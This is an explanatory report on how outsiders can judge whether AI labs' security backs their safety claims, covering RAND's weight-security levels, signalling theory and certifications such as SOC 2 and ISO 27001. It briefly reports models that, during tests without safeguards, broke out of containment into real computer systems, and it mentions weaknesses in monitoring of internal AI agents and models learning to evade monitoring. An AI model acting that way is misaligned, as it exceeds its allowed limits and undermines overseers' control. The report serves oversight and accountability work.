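# How outsiders can check whether an AI lab's security matches its safety claims

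## Safety claims, security claims and what outsiders can see

AI labs are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They publish safety claims, which are statements that some risk from these models is under control, and many of these claims depend on the lab's own computer security. In May 2025, for instance, the American lab Anthropic announced that it had taken steps to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers this claim covers, including criminal hacker groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees who have no access to the systems that handle the weights.

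That promise would be false if even one forgotten copy of the weights sat on a poorly guarded server that an ordinary criminal gang could break into, whether or not anyone had stolen it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes this case and explains that good defences elsewhere do not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists. A theft might also go unnoticed, because copying leaves the original in place and the most skilled intruders usually stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

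Customers, governments and the public cannot search a lab's servers, so they have to infer how carefully the lab runs its systems from visible evidence of its security work. This evidence includes certificates, published test results, rewards for people who report flaws, incident notices and the occasional audit.

### Four meanings of "secure"

A lab that calls itself secure may mean that nobody can steal its model weights, that customers' data is safe, that its safeguards run everywhere it says they do, or that its dangerous tests stay contained.

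Frontier weights fill terabytes, so a lab can slow a thief by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Customer data consists of prompts, documents and account details, and a leak harms the customers but doesn't give anyone the model. The safeguards are largely classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' requests and the model's answers and block content such as help with a biological weapon. They protect only the access routes where they are switched on. Containment applies when a lab or an outside evaluator turns safeguards off to test, for example, whether the model can break into a computer network. The promise is that the model will attack only the dummy targets.

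These claims can pull against one another. Anthropic is moving towards keeping exchanges with its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks consist of many harmless-looking requests and show up only when someone examines them together. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, notes the cost to customers who wanted the company to keep nothing. (A risk report is a lab's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models and of the safeguards it relies on.)

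An episode from April 2026 shows how a lab can meet one claim and fail another. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, which was running without its biological classifiers. Nobody took weights or reached customer data, and Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

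From May 2025 until April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the classifiers on all of Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The same setting disabled the logging that would have recorded suspicious ones. In 2025 Anthropic had listed classifiers "consistent across environments" as a measure for partners' systems, though it is debatable whether a contractor platform counts as such an environment. The company later admitted that it had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 risk report.

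In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three containment failures in which its models, while being tested without cyber safeguards, got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment had an unintended internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", but says the company's internal security posture "was not a contributing factor". These statements are compatible because "security" refers to how the tests were run in the first and to the company's own network in the second.

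### What a lab writes and what it does

Operational security is what a lab does day to day to keep its systems, data, models and tests under control, while a written policy describes what the lab intends to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies and finds commitments on securing model weights in eleven. This count doesn't show whether the companies keep those commitments. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Anyone can check online that a framework has been written and published, but implementation and compliance happen inside the company.

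Two-party control is an example of the gap. Under Anthropic's rules, an employee who wants access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. The protection this gives depends on how many exceptions engineers have granted and whether the second person reads the request. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining work.

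Another control at Anthropic offers some evidence on the second point. The company's coding agent often asks employees to approve a command before running it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that this review looked weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command, probably because almost every command is harmless and people grow less careful. Approving access to weights is rarer and more serious, so employees may be more careful about it, but nobody could tell by reading the policy.

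Safety research studies how models behave and how to change that behaviour, while operational security is largely a matter of permissions, configurations, logs and patches. Anthropic made this distinction after the July incidents. It classed the unguarded internet connection as an operational failure, and the models' readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions. The two kinds of work also compete for people. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, and in spring 2026 the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and rotated some researchers into safeguards and security. An outsider can learn very little from a lab's alignment papers about whether those engineers finished their work.

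### Why safety claims depend on security

Suppose a lab grants that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but argues that the risk is low because classifiers block such requests. This holds only if every user reaches the model through the lab's own systems. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, without classifiers or monitoring. The model's training to refuse such requests is part of the weights, but Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a cross-industry task force on lab security, points out in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove that training.

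Theft also spares the attacker the cost of training the model, which is much more expensive than running it. RAND cites a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and puts the 2024 cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would still need the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights.

Better safeguards can make stealing a model relatively more attractive, because they close legitimate-looking routes to dangerous help, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic makes this argument about itself.

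Some safety claims stay true even if the model is stolen, such as the claim that it is too weak to help with a weapon. But labs can rely on that kind of claim less and less. Anthropic, for example, adopted its 2025 protections because it could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed them.

Operational facts have already led Anthropic to change its published safety ratings. After finding the gap in its classifiers, it retroactively raised its February 2026 risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic made the same change for the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The weapons change is more telling, because Anthropic said its arguments on misalignment probably still supported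 "very low" and that it had raised that rating out of caution.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used vocabulary for weight security comes from RAND. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff. They estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand.

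| Level | Attack it should stop | Typical attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random | Multi-factor login, basic access control |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional efforts | Individual professionals; capable groups with little interest in this target | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews, payment for reported flaws |
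| SL3 | Organised crime and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on data leaving, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same states, on the handful of targets they want most | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

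The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A lab that has adopted one measure from the SL4 list may still be at SL2 if it has neglected security at its offices or suppliers. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any defence would seriously hinder one of the most capable states. RAND does not present the scale as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

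Anthropic's "ASL-3" is different from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 counts insider threats among the attackers to stop, but ASL-3 excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well behind, and added that this was "not publicly stated anywhere". *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Both are informed guesses, published without an assessment that a reader could check. The difference between them could reflect a year of progress or two people judging differently.

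Evidence is better for the top of the scale. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that stopping nation-state attackers with novel techniques would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved", and in August it added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Anthropic's admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but its remark about competitors deserves less weight because it is an outsider there too. A first revision of a standard for the top level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026, but getting from a specification to a working data centre takes much more work.

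A lab's security level can also fall while its defences stay the same. RAND rated attackers by what they could do in 2024, and AI has since made break-ins faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

The scale covers only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out a parallel scale for research know-how, which is harder to contain because some of it can be passed on in a short conversation. Neither scale covers whether safeguards are running or tests are contained.

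### Who the outsiders are

Business customers get the most paperwork. They can read certificates, send questions to the lab's security staff and often, after signing a confidentiality agreement, see an accounting firm's report on the lab's controls. Most of this concerns the safety of their own data. Investors can ask similar questions before they invest, and a publicly traded lab must describe its risks in public filings. Insurers see the lab's answers on an application form, its past insurance claims and the results of any scan of its internet-facing systems.

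Regulators can demand documents that nobody else gets, within the limits of the law they enforce. Researchers can test the public model and any system that the lab invites them to attack. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, includes a model's "security posture" in its definition of third-party evaluation, but evaluating it requires the lab's cooperation. In one such case, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

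The public relies on press reports and whatever labs publish. Anthropic (2026) proposes a federal law under which developers would issue a risk report at least every six months, but it acknowledges that transparency alone is not enough.

Almost none of these people can see the models that a lab uses only internally, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* identifies as the most opaque to outsiders. These include versions without safeguards and versions with access to the systems that train other models, and their theft could do some of the worst damage.

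### The case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep much of this private. A detailed account of a lab's defences saves an attacker weeks of reconnaissance, and anyone can use a published flaw until engineers fix it. RAND accepts that labs hold information they cannot responsibly share. Anthropic withheld the weapon scenarios behind its 2025 safeguards to avoid encouraging attempts. AI labs also have a reason that banks and power companies do not, which is that a later model could learn how to avoid monitoring from text in its training data. Partly for this reason, Anthropic left the known weaknesses of its internal monitoring out of its public August 2026 report.

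Secrecy still makes the company's claims harder to check. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* observes that the August report lists ten controls that protect the weights and blacks out caveats on six of them, without indicating which six. Readers therefore know that most of the controls have some limitation, but not which ones. They also cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company. Anthropic had its own model, Mythos 5, review a draft against internal documents. The Next Web reports that one criticism from this review was that the company had removed an important incident entirely when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

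RAND objects more broadly that when a break-in could hurt people far outside the company, one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat affects them too, so outsiders need some way to question it. A lab could answer many of their questions without revealing secrets. It reveals little by naming the attackers it cannot stop, as Anthropic does. When outsiders do need the secret details, a lab has much less reason to withhold them from a vetted examiner who has signed a confidentiality agreement than from the public.

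## How to tell whether a signal predicts good security

A signal is anything an outsider can observe, such as a certificate or a published test, that might distinguish a lab with good security from one without it. It is evidence of good security only if well-secured labs have it more often than badly secured ones. Customers learn very little from a certificate that almost every lab holds, even if getting it took months of work.

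A signal's likelihood ratio is the share of well-secured organisations that show the signal, divided by the share of badly secured ones that show it. At a ratio of 1, the signal provides no information about security. The further the ratio rises above 1, the more confident the signal should make an outsider, while a ratio below 1 should make them more suspicious.

### A worked example with invented numbers

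The numbers in this example are invented because nobody knows the real figures for AI labs. Suppose that 30% of labs are well secured, and that 95% of these hold a certain certificate, as do 85% of the rest. Out of 1,000 labs, 285 of the 300 well-secured ones and 595 of the 700 badly secured ones would hold it. Of those 880 holders, 285, or about 32%, are well secured. Learning that a lab holds the certificate therefore raises the probability that it is well secured from 30% to about 32%.

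Now suppose 60% of the well-secured labs pass a harder test, but only 10% of the others do. Then 180 well-secured labs and 70 others pass, so a lab that passes has a 72% chance of being well secured.

| Invented figures | Certificate | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of well-secured labs with the signal | 95% | 60% |
| Share of badly secured labs with the signal | 85% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 6 |
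| Chance of good security if the signal is present | 32% | 72% |
| Chance of good security if the signal is absent | 12.5% | 16% |

Nearly all labs have a certificate, though, so lacking one lowers the estimate of a lab's security more than failing the harder test does.

The calculation is quicker with odds, because an observer can multiply them by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 7, multiplied by 6, become 18 to 7, or 72%. The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. A sceptic who thought that only 5% of labs were well secured would arrive at 24% after the same test.

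An outsider can combine several signals by multiplying their ratios, but only if the signals are independent, meaning that among labs with equally good security, having one signal doesn't make a lab more likely to have another. Three certificates as weak as the one above would raise the estimate from 30% to about 37% if they were independent, and by less if they relied on the same paperwork.

### Signals that a bad lab would struggle to send

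A badly secured lab also wants to look good, so something has to stop it from sending the same signals as a careful one. The standard account of what could stop it comes from the economics of hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell productive applicants from unproductive ones but can see how much education they have. In one example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. A unit of education, counting effort as well as money, costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers half as much.

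The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises any applicant's pay by 1. If the threshold is 1.5 units, reaching it would cost less productive applicants 1.5, so they don't do it. More productive applicants do, because it costs them only 0.75 and leaves them 0.25 better off. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this example doesn't improve anyone's work.

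The sorting depends entirely on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, Spence explains, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Expense alone therefore doesn't make a signal informative, since a careless lab can pay an auditor's fee as easily as a careful lab of the same size. Outsiders would learn more from a test in which professional attackers try to reach the model weights and then publish what they found. A careful lab would have little to prepare, while a careless one would have to track down forgotten copies, cut back access rights and repair its logging, all of which would improve its security.

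Large AI labs have a reputation for honesty to protect, unlike the job applicants in Spence's model, who look for work too rarely to have one. Even a statement that was easy to make can therefore hurt a lab if it is false. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls public commitments of this sort "tying hands" and distinguishes them from sunk costs, such as spending on test facilities, which the sender pays whatever happens later. A lab that breaks such a commitment is penalised only if somebody notices, and few outsiders can tell when model weights are poorly protected.

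Technology can also make a signal easier to fake. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models how AI assistance changes who can imitate whom, and finds that when imitation is easier, people may have to signal more to prove the same ability. Security policies and answers to customers' questionnaires are likely examples of signals that have become easier to fake, since a language model can draft them for a lab that does none of what they describe.

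### When the worst applicants want the badge most

Some signals have a likelihood ratio below 1. One cause is adverse selection, in which those with the most to hide are the most eager to accept an offer, and the party making it can't tell them apart from the rest. Insurers face this when people buy more cover because they expect to claim.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, measured how well a privacy seal predicted whether a website was trustworthy. The study covered about half a million popular sites, some of which displayed a seal from the company TRUSTe. Edelman judged the sites using automated tests by another firm, SiteAdvisor, which gave each site a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed any programs the site offered to check for spyware. By these tests, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared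 with 2.5% of those without it. TRUSTe had certified 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so visitors should have trusted a site less if it displayed the seal.

TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) replied to the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, TRUSTe's members could still be worse than average, because rejecting some applicants and improving the others doesn't necessarily bring members up to the average. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, and that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Edelman answers that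 visitors read a seal as a general sign of good business practice, whatever its rules cover.

A rival seal from BBBOnLine required a more detailed evaluation, and the same calculation gives it a ratio of about 2.4. But that ratio is based on only three untrustworthy members, and the difference was not statistically significant. The stricter scheme issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

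If business customers demand a certificate from every supplier, both good and bad labs will get one, which pushes the ratio towards 1 but not below it. Adverse selection is a bigger danger with optional signals, especially if a lab with something to hide can choose a lenient assessor.

### Four questions to ask of any signal

An outsider needs to know which systems and attackers a signal covers, how old it is and who paid for it before guessing at its likelihood ratio.

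People easily overlook which controls a signal covers, because so many different controls are called security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives labs credit for their promise to protect model weights only if they have controls around the weights themselves, not for general good practice in cybersecurity. Similarly, a flawless inspection of the servers that hold the weights would have missed the switched-off classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

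The age of a signal matters because good security consists largely of habits, which can lapse. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, found that the speed at which administrators install security patches was consistently the second-best predictor of outcomes, after the attack surface (everything an intruder could try to get in through). An organisation that patched promptly last spring may have stopped since, and some attackers can turn a new flaw into a working break-in within hours, long before the next annual review. A badge can also lose value over time. On a wider count of TRUSTe's members, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 in January 1998 and 3.4% among the 1,554 eight years later.

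The best evidence on whether it matters who pays an auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire the private auditors who measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. The market price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. For half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements unannounced. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

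Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely stated that a reading was within the legal limit. The new one cut these false passes by 80%, and the plants went on to pollute less. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. But the four changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues cannot separate the effect of central payment from that of the repeat visits.

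A lab that publishes its own test results pays for the evidence, selects it and writes it up. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which draws on interviews about detecting AI systems that escape control, advises treating labs' safety disclosures like any interested party's account of itself.

A defence that works against one attacker may do much less against another. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites Google data on device-based login checks, which ask for proof of identity beyond a password. The checks stopped 94% of phishing attacks, in which a fake message tricks someone into giving up a password, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Someone reading that a lab passed a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, should ask whether the testers had the time, money and inside help of the attackers named in the lab's claim. For example, two weeks of testing from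 outside the network doesn't show whether the lab could stop a bribed engineer.

### Why nobody has measured the ratio for AI labs

To measure a likelihood ratio, a researcher needs many organisations and has to know which of them are well secured. There are too few AI labs to meet the first requirement. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in "a handful of companies". Suppose there are ten labs, three of them well secured, and the harder test from the example works about as well as it should. Two of the three good labs pass, and so does one of the seven bad ones. If the test were worthless and three labs passed it by luck, at least two of those three would still be well secured 18% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they take a finding seriously.

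A researcher testing whether a signal predicts good security would not know which labs have good security. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in proves a system insecure, but no observation proves one secure. Years without trouble may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet. Rare attacks also make it harder to compare systems with and without a defence. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a defence works would probably require watching millions of users for several years. Finding no difference wouldn't prove the defence useless, since it may matter only in a rare event, as lifeboats matter only when a ship sinks.

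Many studies use known breaches as a stand-in for bad security. Sokol and Wang's *A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security* explains that researchers cannot observe the underlying risk, and that few usable breaches remain once they exclude firms without public data. Known breaches can be a misleading measure. In one study the review describes, companies with a technology committee on the board were more likely to have reported breaches. The committees may be useless, but it is at least as plausible that these companies notice and report more breaches, or that they set up a committee because they were exposed. Known thefts of model weights would be an especially poor measure of security because such thefts can go unnoticed.

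In *SoK*, a review of attempts to quantify cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple comparisons can link higher security spending, or installing updates, to more break-ins. Banks, for instance, invest heavily in defence but also attract more attacks than most firms. Woods and Böhme find that better security does go with fewer compromises once studies account for threat and exposure, particularly when they measure security in several ways. The field has not settled its standards of proof. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

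Herley's partial solution is to state the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, a lab could claim that a team with the skills of a criminal gang, given a month, will not reach the weights. One successful team would refute this, whereas "our weights are secure" is untestable. The specific claim also gives "well secured" a definite meaning, which is necessary for any likelihood ratio. If the team fails, the test still shows nothing about whether the lab could stop a state intelligence agency.

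### When evidence from other industries carries over

Most evidence about security signals comes from organisations that do not build AI. That evidence is a fair guide to AI labs where the same mechanism operates. For example, labs use email, laptops and cloud accounts as other organisations do, and criminals can attack these in the same ways, through stolen passwords and unpatched flaws.

The main lesson of *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* is that how an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared whole companies by their insurance claims, multi-factor login came last of eleven controls. The review suggests that companies may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Either way, a lab's statement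 that it uses multi-factor login deserves little weight without details of where and how.

The Gujarat result should also partly carry over, because an auditor who depends on a client for repeat business has the same motive in any industry. The remedy is harder to copy, because a second team can remeasure a chimney a few weeks later, but a lab's network changes constantly and has no single reading to compare.

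Evidence is scarcest for the aspects of security that are specific to AI. Researchers mostly study the equipment a company exposes to the internet, because they can measure it, but protecting model weights depends on internal controls, such as limits on who may copy them. Insurance claims, another common measure, record only the losses a company has noticed. Neither kind of data shows whether a lab's safeguards are running or whether its dangerous tests are contained.

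Labs may also be more alike than companies in general. A signal that separates firms running unsupported software from firms with a competent security team may not separate wealthy technology companies that all have such teams. The data are also ageing, since the review gathered its studies in 2023, before AI had sped up attacks nearly as much as it has now. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry, some from companies assessing their own products, although the review describes it as somewhat reassuring that the results favour routine maintenance over anything a vendor could sell.

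AI labs also face different attackers, since few ordinary companies have to plan for a foreign intelligence service determined to steal one particular file. Evidence of failure therefore transfers more readily than evidence of success, because a lab that cannot keep ordinary criminals away from its weights will not keep out a state, but one that has done so may still be vulnerable to a state.

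## SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other certifications

A business customer that asks an AI lab for proof of its security will usually receive a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on controls the company has described, although people speak of "SOC 2 certification". The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, publishes the standards for these reports. Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, explains in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy) that the auditor must reach the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. She objects to SOC 2 badges because two companies with the same badge may have had entirely different things examined.

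### How a SOC 2 examination works

The company first describes a system, such as the service through which customers use a model, and the software, staff and suppliers behind it. It then chooses one or more of five sets of criteria for the examination to cover: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). The company also lists its controls, the specific rules and mechanisms it uses to meet the criteria, such as requiring departing employees to return their laptops.

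The company hires and pays a licensed accounting firm, which judges whether the company's controls suit the criteria and then tests those controls. Patrick McKenzie, a software entrepreneur who was once a compliance officer, describes such a test in the podcast episode *Delve into compliance theatre*. The auditor asks how many people left during the period and is told 117. The auditor, not the company, picks nine names from the list and asks whether each person returned their laptop, and how quickly. McKenzie says a brief silence and some terrified messages between colleagues often follow.

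This kind of sampling often catches widespread failures but usually misses rare ones. If 12 of the 117 laptops were missing, a random sample of nine names would include at least one of them about 64% of the time. If only one were missing, the sample would include it about 8% of the time. This limits what a clean result could show about the security of model weights, since a thief needs only one badly guarded copy.

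The auditor records each test, its result and any exceptions, which are cases where a control did not work. The overall opinion can still be favorable if there are a few exceptions. If the failures are serious, the auditor either qualifies the opinion, stating that the controls met the criteria except in certain respects, or concludes that they did not meet the criteria. Some controls operate only after a particular event, such as a break-in. If no such event occurred, the auditor notes that they could not test the control.

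A Type I report covers only the design of the controls on one date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. The laptop test belongs to Type II because it requires a list of people who left. A Type I report is therefore close to a policy review, and only Type II offers evidence of what a company does day to day.

### What to look for in a SOC 2 report

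Companies may share SOC 2 reports only with readers who know enough about the system to understand them, so the public rarely sees one. A report usually has five parts, and the auditor writes only some of them.

| Part of the report | Who writes it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Auditor | Type I or II, the dates, any qualification |
| Management's assertion | Company | A signed promise that the description is accurate, with no independent evidence |
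| System description | Company | Which products and environments are included, and which suppliers are left out |
| Controls, tests and results | Company lists the controls; auditor writes the rest | Exceptions, untested controls, how the auditor tested |
| Other information | Company | Its explanations for any exceptions |

The system description is the most important part to read closely because it shows which systems the audit covered. If a lab trains its models on one set of machines and serves customers from another, a clean report on the customer-facing machines doesn't rule out very poor security on the training machines.

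A company can also leave its subcontractors' controls out of its SOC 2 report. A lab that rents computers may exclude the cloud provider's guards and locks because the provider has its own SOC 2 report. A reader then needs both reports to check that together they cover everything that matters. Each report should also list the controls that are the customer's job, such as closing the accounts of the customer's former staff.

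The report's descriptions of the tests show how thoroughly the auditor checked. An auditor who inspected the approval records for 25 requests has better evidence than one who asked a manager whether requests get approved. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on questioning managers. It suggests asking whether the controls fit the industry's risks and whether the report seems specific to the system it covers.

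Readers can also check the auditor. Accounting firms that do this work undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of it. The AICPA has a public database of each firm's status. *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), by the accounting firm Plante Moran, recommends asking for the review itself and asking whether the auditor has a relationship with a company that sells compliance software. Such a relationship can be harmless, but Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* explains that it threatens the auditor's independence if the software company can limit the evidence the auditor obtains or the deficiencies the auditor reports.

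### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. An organisation that wants a certificate decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It then writes a statement of applicability, explaining which of the 93 reference controls in the standard's 2022 edition apply. A company that writes no software, for instance, can justify leaving out the controls on secure programming.

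For ISO 27001, an accredited certification body first reviews the company's security documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to check whether the company follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. Unlike a SOC 2 report, it shows only that the company passed. It is usually a page or two long, with a brief statement of scope, and the auditor's tests and findings stay private. A customer who wants to know more can ask for the statement of applicability, but this is the company's own account of its controls.

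ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to managing AI. An organisation has to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its AI systems could affect people and keep records on matters such as data. A certificate shows that an auditor found a working process for managing AI risks. The standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be, and it was not designed to test whether anyone could steal one.

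Neither these two standards nor SOC 2 specifies an attacker that the organisation must be able to stop, so nobody can convert a certificate into one of RAND's security levels. A lab could earn all three with defences that would stop a hobbyist but not a criminal gang, provided it had assessed its risks, chosen plausible controls and applied them consistently.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold

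By the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud all listed SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates on their trust pages, where companies publish security information for customers. Because all three have them, these reports and certificates do not set any of the companies apart. Anthropic also announced an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, and Google Cloud obtained one too.

OpenAI lists its SOC 2 report as covering its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, while Google's certificates cover named cloud and office products. Anthropic names the standards on its trust page, but customers have to request the documents to see the exact scope. The public cannot tell from any of this whether an auditor examined the clusters where the labs train their models, or every place where they keep weights.

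A report on a customer product probably covers some copies of the weights indirectly. The servers that answer customers' requests must hold the model, so controls on who can log in to those servers also protect the weights. Copies that researchers use for training, testing or internal work could be on other systems, which an auditor would examine only if the lab included them in its description.

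A lab could choose to include the security controls behind its safety commitments in a SOC 2 Type II examination. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to model weights would suit this well. The auditor would pick some cases from the list of everyone who received access during the period and check whether a second person had approved each one and whether the permission had expired on time. The results would be much better evidence that the lab follows the rule than the written rule itself.

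### Do certified organisations have fewer breaches?

The most careful comparison comes from American hospitals. Under a federal scheme, hospitals attested to "meaningful use" of electronic health records, which included protecting patients' data. Researchers matched hospitals that had attested to the first stage with similar hospitals that had not, and compared the change in the number of breaches between the two groups. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups, such as one having always had better security staff.

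The hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but didn't improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first, possibly because new procedures led hospitals to notice more mistakes, and eventually fell. The researchers found no link with malicious breaches by insiders, which is discouraging for AI labs, which need to stop employees who might sell the weights. But health-record rules differ substantially from SOC 2 and ISO 27001, so the pattern may not carry over exactly.

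One explanation for mixed results is that some organisations change how people work when they adopt a standard, while others adopt it symbolically, for the sake of the certificate. Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, in *The Role of Employees’ Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that held an ISO 27001 certificate in 2017, when a breach exposed the data of more than 147 million people. The standard requires organisations to watch for new vulnerabilities and deal with them, but Equifax's employees had failed to patch a known one. Its subsidiaries had also relied on the certificate instead of doing proper reviews of their own.

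Danylak and colleagues tested what makes employees take a certificate seriously. They asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud company, and told them that breaking the rules was either likely or unlikely to cause a security breach, and either likely or unlikely to drive customers away. The participants then read about a colleague who shared a password to save time, and answered questions about what they would do. People who saw a greater security threat felt more fear, which made them more willing to follow the rules. Those who saw a greater threat of losing customers were less willing, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected, and they call for more research. This is tentative evidence that managers who present a certificate as a sales requirement may weaken its effect, since the study measured only intentions in an imaginary company.

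The figure for Cyber Essentials is much more favourable. This British government scheme requires five basic technical measures: firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and prompt patching. The government cites insurance data showing that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims. The controls could cause some of this difference, since *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* also found patching to be a strong predictor of outcomes. But careful organisations are more likely to join the scheme, so a simple comparison of claims includes the effect of their existing habits. Edelman's study of TRUSTe's privacy seals shows that a badge can instead attract worse applicants than average.

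A-LIGN's *The Business Case for Compliance* claims that the major certifications bring "approximately 50% fewer security breaches". The figure comes from a survey of 500 security and compliance managers about their own organisations. A-LIGN sells audits and does not explain how it compared organisations of different sizes or in different industries, so without a published method the figure is marketing. The paper also reports that the finding holds for SOC 1, an examination of controls that affect customers' financial reporting, so the difference more likely reflects the kind of company that buys audits than the effect of certification.

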